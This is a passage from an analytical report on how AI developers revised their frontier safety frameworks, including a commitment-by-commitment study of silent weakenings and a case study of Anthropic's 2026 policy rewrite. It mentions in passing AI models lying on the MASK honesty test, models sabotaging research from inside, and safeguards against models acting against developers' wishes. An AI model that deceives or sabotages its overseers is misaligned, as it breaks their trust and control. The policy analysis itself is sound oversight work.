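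Choosing a different R does not solve this. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, an earlier paper by Lohmann, describes a government that can dismiss its central banker at a cost. The threat of dismissal makes the banker give way to the government after extreme economic shocks, when doing so is likely to be justified. Because dismissal is costly, the banker can hold firm the rest of the time. A fixed R would likewise let Calder weaken a rule only when the saving was large. But a fixed R can't distinguish a saving that is large because the rule was badly mistaken from one that is large only because the model will sell very well.

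A loss of reputation would help if its size depended on whether the change was justified. Suppose the loss is worth $5 million for a correction and $50 million for a retreat, and outsiders notice 90% of changes. A correction then costs Calder $4.5 million on average and a retreat $45 million, so Calder makes the correction and avoids the retreat. But this depends on outsiders judging accurately which kind of change they are seeing. If they mistake one kind for the other 20% of the time, the expected cost of a retreat falls to $36.9 million, and Calder goes ahead with it.

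Lohmann's 2003 article suggests that such an audience is possible but hard to find. Germany's central bank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small group of specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters can punish a breach much more severely, but Lohmann thinks they are too inattentive to tell whether it was justified. AI developers probably face the same trade-off, because only a few specialists can judge a change to a biology test and most customers will never read it.

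### Telling a correction from a retreat

Outsiders can look for five kinds of evidence.

| Test | Suggests a correction | Suggests a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The author learned something after writing the rule, and publishes it | The author already knew it, or keeps the evidence private |
| Reasons given before the rule bound | The author had said which findings would lead it to change the rule | The reason first appears together with the change |
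| Timing against a product launch | The old rule was not holding up any model | The old rule would have delayed a model close to launch |
| Replacement by an equivalent safeguard | An equally binding safeguard against the same danger takes over | Nothing replaces the rule, or only a plan or a weaker promise does |
| Willingness to tighten | The author also tightens rules at real cost to itself | The author only loosens rules, or tightens those that cost it nothing |

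Each of these tests can mislead. The organisation that wrote the standard usually controls the evidence, so a useful check is whether it would have tightened a rule on evidence of the same quality. The absence of accidents should count for little. NASA grew more confident in its shuttle seals as flights returned safely, although the seals were still faulty.

Reasons given in advance for changing a framework only count if they are specific. Nearly every framework includes a warning that it may change as the science develops, which would cover any change. It would mean much more if Calder had written, a year earlier, that it would drop its written test if high scorers did no better than low scorers in a laboratory trial.

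Good evidence about a rule often arrives with the model that tests it, so suspicious timing does not prove a retreat. Kydland and Prescott suggested reducing this kind of doubt in economic policy by having new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. They also suggested making rules hard to change except in emergencies. Two years is a very long time in AI, but a developer could apply the old rule to any model already in training and the looser one only to later models. It could still tighten rules immediately.

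Readers need to judge a replacement by what it does about the danger. A monthly report on biological risk, however thorough, is not equivalent to a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Merely counting the times a developer has tightened its standard can also make its record look better than it is, because ten stricter reporting rules may matter less than one abandoned promise to pause.

The tests also work better on individual commitments than on a whole revision, which may contain dozens of changes. Calder might drop its written test for good reasons and, in the same document, replace a firm promise to run laboratory trials with a statement that it hopes to run them.

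## What changed when developers revised their frameworks?

When developers revised their safety frameworks, they loosened about three times as many existing commitments as they tightened, and they clearly announced only about a third of all their changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks one commitment at a time.

The study covers nine companion documents and 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including some files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. The seven developers with more than one labelled version have made nineteen revisions in total. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions in full and recorded 710 instances of a commitment, counting a commitment again each time it went through a revision. Five of the remaining seven are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline,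 so readers can already see every change in the text.

### How the study traces a commitment

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looks for a counterpart in the newer one and decides whether any difference is material. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then classifies the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and classifies anything in the newer version without a counterpart in the older one as added.

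The coding rules rank commitments by the strength of their wording, from "must" and "will" at the top, through "intend to" and "aim to", to "may" and finally "recommend". A plain description of what the company does counts as strongly as "must" or "will". Dropping an item from a list that follows "including" is a material change, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not, because the rule still applies without the example. A commitment that gets tighter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened.

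Zhu then classifies each change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, without comparing the old and new versions. A change is announced if the reader would know which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed. Otherwise, the change is silent.

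In February 2026, for example, Microsoft weakened its commitment to discuss possible improvements to its framework. In the first version it promised to do this every six months, and in the new one it promises to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft's changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the discussions can now be less frequent, so Zhu codes it as partly announced. The stated reason is also weak. The EU's code of practice, for one, requires a review at least every twelve months, and a company that holds one every six months already complies.

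### How much of the change did developers announce?

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its safety framework in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 31% on the lenient measure, which excludes them.

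Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest in the study. In it, the company explained in detail why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it left out many smaller changes. Anthropic described its new schedule for Risk Reports without mentioning that it had dropped a rule requiring a full assessment whenever a model passed a set increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind its training. It also did not mention deleting a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

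Zhu counts 392 material changes across the eight revisions for which developers published an account of the changes. These accounts omit 64% of the changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient standard that accepts a mention of the right area. For about a third of the changes, therefore, developers indicated the area but didn't say what had changed.

The table gives Zhu's counts for all twelve revisions. "Loosened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere.

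| Revision | Older commitments | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
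| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
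| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Longer accounts did not mention a much larger share of the changes than short ones. On the strict reading, developers that used lists left 61% of their changes unmentioned, compared with 70% for those that used continuous prose, but with eight revisions this gap could easily be chance. Accounts with more items tended to leave a smaller share unmentioned, but this pattern nearly disappears when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes they had to cover.

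A redline shows what changed more completely than a changelog does. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while a reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two on a strict reading. Readers of the redline still had to work out which edits mattered, and for two of the five changes Anthropic never indicated whether the rule had become looser or tighter.

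Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines showing what it changed. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote for legal purposes. The current version has a changelog describing what changed in each version, but people outside Anthropic can no longer check it against the withdrawn texts.

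A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which are absent from the earlier one. Of the two developers in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

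### Did the frameworks get weaker?

Zhu traced 306 material changes to an older commitment. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, and only eight of the 230 were moves. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out, so no single company accounts for it. Three revisions went against this pattern: Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2, and xAI's minor revision of December 2025.

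Two choices in the method raise the share of changes classed as weakened, which is 75%. First, mixed changes count as weakened. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share falls to 70%. The second choice, which has a larger effect, is to count only commitments that can be traced from an older version. The 306 changes therefore exclude 173 new commitments. If these are included, weakened commitments make up about 48% of all material changes.

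Neither percentage measures how strong a framework is. Meta's revision alone accounts for 57 of the 173 new commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the recently updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller but says they have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

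Weakening a commitment isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky asks critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is dishonourable. Zhu's counts are compatible with this, since they record only whether a commitment was strengthened or weakened.

Developers were less open about loosening their frameworks than about tightening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings and 62% of additions. The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, where the company clearly announced eight of ten strengthenings but none of six weakenings. Anthropic's 2024 revision was the exception, with 45% of weakenings and 60% of strengthenings silent.

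Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, which gives no reason for omissions to favour the company. The pattern offers only modest support for decoupling, though, because the gap almost vanishes on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. Developers mentioned the rules they loosened about as often as the ones they tightened, but described the loosened ones more vaguely. This could be innocent, since a new, stricter test is easy to describe in a line, while a dozen small relaxations tend to be grouped under a heading such as "less prescriptive requirements". The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI and four from Anthropic's version 3.0.

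### Three changes in the companies' own words

Google DeepMind sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model had to result in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to meet it. Version 3.0 changed the phrase to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which no longer specifies how much acceleration counts as substantial or which years to compare it with.

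Under Zhu's rules, whatever follows "e.g." is an illustration, so losing the "2x" might not be material by itself. But Google DeepMind also dropped the base period and, in the same sentence, changed "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to "has been used". Read literally, the new threshold would not cover a model capable of accelerating AI development until somebody had used it to do so.

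Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Zhu counts the change as partly announced, because the company mentioned the definitions but not the loss of precision. Google DeepMind also pointed out that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. If those early safeguards are good, narrowing the threshold adds little risk, but outsiders would need to see the safeguards to confirm this. Press coverage followed the company's emphasis, with SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) leading with the new threshold for harmful manipulation.

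In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Version 2 drops this promise and has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI will bring in outsiders to test safeguards if it thinks this is necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the dropped promise. OpenAI may well have continued to give outsiders access, but a government that was refused access could no longer cite the framework.

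The same revision included another change that OpenAI did not list in its changelog, though this one is easier to defend. Under a new footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by compression or fine-tuning, will not ordinarily need extra safeguards. A compressed copy of a weak model is usually no more dangerous than the original, but fine-tuning is less obviously safe because further training can add abilities. OpenAI could have listed this change without much embarrassment, so its omission suggests that developers also leave out changes they have little reason to hide.

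Meta openly loosened a rule. Its changelog shows that the response to a model at the high-risk threshold changed from "Do not release" in version 1.1 of its framework to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. The effect may be smaller than the wording suggests, because under version 1.1 staff already had to reduce such a model's risk to moderate. Version 2 also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack.

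Meta had been less open a year earlier. In March 2025 it replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number. It deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones available. Zhu found nine such replacements among all the developers. Most corrected spelling, links or formatting, and only Meta's contained material changes.

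Naver, a South Korean company, had aimed to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Version 2.0 of its framework instead calls for evaluations before and after launch. Naver said in a press release that it was replacing a single criterion based on performance with separate ones for context, use and impact. That could be a better way to choose what to test, since a small model in a hospital may deserve more attention than a large one that writes advertisements. But the old rule specified when Naver had to evaluate its models, and outsiders could have checked whether it did.

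### What scoring the frameworks adds

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, and OpenAI came within a point of it. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, was third with 24%.

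A developer that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%. Much of the weakness is therefore due to most developers not adopting provisions that already exist elsewhere in the industry. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing provisions would add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Committees, risk officers and audits are long established, and a developer could copy them from banks. Methods for estimating the risk of an AI model are much less mature, and the best existing provisions for risk estimation would reach only 39%.

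xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, which let them see how the new wording affected the marks.

In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it may do so. These edits lowered its scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

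xAI's February document was a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it removed the thresholds. The timing makes this look like a retreat, although a company has more excuse for changing a draft than a finished policy. xAI did not publish an explanation for the change.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework scored lower than version 2.0 in several places. Version 2.0 listed the evidence the company would use to monitor a released model, including attempted misuse and continued testing. Version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring". The wording on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, changed from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance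 function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

The two studies agree about these revisions but aren't fully independent. Zhu calibrated the coding rules using several of Stelling and colleagues' comparisons, including the one about the missing "2x".

Google DeepMind then tightened some of its rules in version 3.1, seven months after version 3.0. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added lower capability levels that trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the critical threshold. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Version 3.1 does not restore the "2x", but it partly addresses the concern about version 3.0 because the company now has a stated duty to act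 below the critical threshold.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

Zhu designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disputed cases. No other human coded the changes. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under assessment, did the first pass. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction.

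The results show no obvious sign that Claude favoured its maker. Anthropic's version 3.0 has one of the highest shares of weakenings in the study, at 93%, and leaving Anthropic out would lower the overall share to 67%. But every check on the coding also used Claude models, so a blind spot they all share would have gone undetected. Coding by people outside the project, or at least by another company's models, would be a better test.

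The checks themselves were fairly demanding. They use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Three new runs of the model agreed with one another at 0.92 or better on whether a change was material, but agreed with Zhu's codes at only about 0.70 on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu therefore re-examined all 249 disputed rows, had new instances of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers, and revised the codes a second time. Over the whole process, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the strict rate is much more robust to recoding.

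Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They matched Zhu closely on what had changed and in which direction, with agreement scores above 0.9. On whether changes were announced, the score was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The finding that developers are quieter about weakening commitments depends on this distinction, though it held in each round of recoding.

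The counts also give every commitment equal weight. Anthropic's old promise to pause, which could hold back a model for months, counts the same as Microsoft's six-monthly discussion, which takes an afternoon. The results also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If Zhu groups the changes by section and counts a section as announced when the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

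Comparing versions one sentence at a time can also exaggerate how much a developer has dropped. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Zhu finds that the 2024 version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and codes the change as a silent weakening. But in version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training in one situation, when a model in training matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready. Anthropic narrowed its pause commitment in 2024 but did not drop it until 2026.

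It is also unclear whether a silent rate of 64% is high, because nobody has applied the same method to bank regulations or aircraft maintenance manuals, whose authors may be no better at listing their changes. Zhu has published the codes and promises to correct any that a developer shows to be wrong. A detailed reply from a developer would be very informative, since the developers know what they meant to change.

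### When practice changes before the text

Both studies compare documents, so they can miss cases where a developer departs from a rule without editing it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company may also simplify its public text while making its internal procedures stricter.

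The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and apparent violations of those policies. Gallagher describes several cases from the site in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Because the group looks for failures, its cases cannot be used to estimate how often developers keep their commitments, but they include apparent violations that a comparison of policy texts would miss.

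xAI's rule on honesty is the clearest. In August 2025 the company undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. As Gallagher reports, xAI's justification was that the model was for coding and the threshold therefore did not apply. The number stayed in the framework until June 2026, when xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk and, as usual, gave no account of the change. Zhu's method dates this weakening to June 2026, about ten months after xAI first released a model that exceeded the limit.

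In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

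Google's case that month depended on whether it had a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Gallagher's group that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and then that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If the additional evaluations were thorough, Google may have followed its framework without publishing the results.

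## Was Anthropic's 2026 revision a correction or a retreat?

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. The company describes this as correcting a rule that no developer could keep alone, while critics call it a broken promise. Anthropic had already loosened several rules that it found hard to follow in earlier revisions.

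### The 2024 self-assessment

After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had complied. In October 2024, it published four shortfalls alongside version 2.0, which took effect that day.

| What the first policy required | What Anthropic did | What became of the rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished its latest round three days late | Six months instead of three |
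| Test autonomy with specified placeholder tasks | Used other tasks without first updating the policy | Clearer wording |
| Make a set effort to draw out a model's abilities | Left some basic techniques out of some tests | A general duty to match the effort that attackers would make |
| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Did not design its tests in one domain to establish the margin | Informal estimates instead of a fixed margin |

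The missing techniques included letting a model reason step by step and keeping the best of several attempts. Testers who leave these out can underestimate a model's abilities. The safety margin required a test to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Anthropic said its methods could not predict this with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

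Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders could hardly have discovered a missing prompting technique. But it assessed its own lapses, and found minimal risk in all four cases. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that staff needed to track compliance better. A stricter reviewer might have concluded only that compliance tracking needed to improve.

The safety margin is the hardest of the four to judge. If nobody can measure a sixfold margin, a rule that requires one gives little protection, and dropping the rule looks like a correction. But a company that can't tell how close its models are to being dangerous could also respond by stopping earlier. The deadline is easier to judge, because being three days late is a poor reason to double the interval. Anthropic's better argument was that the shorter cycle led to rushed tests.

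Version 2.0 was stricter in some ways. Anthropic added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development, and staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from every threshold. The company also kept its central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covered models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to receive ASL-3 safeguards. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing it, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

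The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a government's control. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so it thought they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about models sabotaging its work from inside, which requires no theft.

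The obvious objection is that Anthropic relaxed a security standard just as it had to meet it. In its note on the change, it did not say whether its security already met the old standard. The argument about numbers is also open to challenge, since a single thief could pass a stolen model on to many people. Still, Anthropic gave a specific reason that security experts could examine, and it published a redline. Whether this was a correction depends on whether the old wording would have forced Anthropic to delay Claude Opus 4, which only the company knows.

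Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had dropped a less noticed commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason, that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", was fair. But the commitment had also set a deadline for deciding what came after ASL-3, and the higher levels were still largely undefined when Anthropic rewrote the policy the following year.

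### What replaced the promise

Version 2.2 opened with Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most clearly for models that could help well-supported teams create new biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry was that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic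 wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on its competitors. Here a "highly capable" model is one that passes the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
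| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, with weak safeguards | Nothing specific | No |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list but follows from it, and it may well be the usual situation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also warned that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

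The other new parts were the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. Anthropic described the Roadmap's contents as public goals that it would grade itself against, not hard commitments. Some were easy to meet. By 2 April, for example, Anthropic had completed the goal of launching ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. In the Risk Reports, the company has to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from competitors' models. This makes a decision to go ahead more visible but does not prevent it.

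### The case for dropping it

Anthropic based its case for the revision on two and a half years of experience. The old policy had led it to build better filters against weapons questions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, and that mostly did not happen.

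One reason was that nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and policy in the United States had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules.

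The remaining problem was that Anthropic thought it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher levels, although it had managed ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had called its own top standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the point of the policy.

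Anthropic's argument about competition bears most directly on the pause. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky's defence went further. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks the strategy of specific commitments was itself a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The company, by contrast, holds that its approach was reasonable but outside conditions were unfavourable. If Karnofsky is right, dropping the commitments corrected a mistake, but Anthropic had by then enjoyed more than two years of goodwill for making them.

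### The critics' case

thezvi argues that people relied on the old promises and that breaking them made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. A company that walks back a promise should pay a price for it, on this view, even if the promise was a mistake and the reasons for breaking it are good. thezvi does thank Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

Anthropic's defenders can reply, as Karnofsky did, that the policy always allowed for revision and that earlier versions warned of this possibility. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it is a weaker answer to people who acted on the promise, such as employees who joined the company because of it. They needed to know how likely Anthropic was to revise the policy, and a general warning gave them little idea of that.

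*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, a second post by thezvi, raises a second objection, that the new text is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents at any time, and the central requirement is a "strong argument" whose strength the company judges. The post also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to others, at least while it is in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

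Anthropic would accept much of this description. It called the Roadmap non-binding and said that ideally third parties would judge every developer's safety arguments. But Anthropic sees the limits of voluntary promises as a reason to stop making some of them and press for regulation, while the critics think a company that believes regulation is coming too slowly has more reason to keep its word in the meantime.

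Some coverage mentioned the rewrite alongside Anthropic's dispute with the American military. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Those limits are in a different policy from the one Anthropic rewrote. Anthropic had set at least one of the new Roadmap's goals by 19 February, so it was already preparing the rewrite when Hegseth issued his deadline.

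### How readers and later revisions changed version 3.0

Readers soon found two unclear passages, and Anthropic reworded both in version 3.1, on 2 April. One was the threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The wording could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement.

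The revised threshold measures progress rather than productivity, which sets a higher bar because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years of progress in one would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The revision made the rule clearer, but Anthropic chose which reading to adopt, and the threshold became laxer for anyone who had understood it as a measure of productivity. Anthropic said on its website that neither clarification significantly changed the substance, but the policy's changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

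The second clarification was that Anthropic remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the policy now includes a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases its commitments don't cover. Critics had objected to the loss of an obligation to pause, and the change made it clearer that Anthropic could choose to pause, as it already could.

Version 3.2, released later in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve external reviewers and request reviews. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers.

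In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model has to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The first change makes the threshold easier to cross, but because of the second, a model that greatly assisted a team but could not replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. The company said only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

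In Version 3.4, released in July, Anthropic again revised the threshold for automated research. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, because it is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. Anthropic also stopped promising to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. At least 200 employees still receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. But it had earlier named staff with regular clearance as a check on excessive redaction, and fewer of them can now compare the full report with the public one.

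### The threshold comes into use

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder to check because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

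ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy. Anthropic then appears to have accepted that it had crossed the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, repeats a claim that the company changed its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" to "has met". It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Both claims are second-hand, so they should be treated with some caution.

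On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI, he said no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

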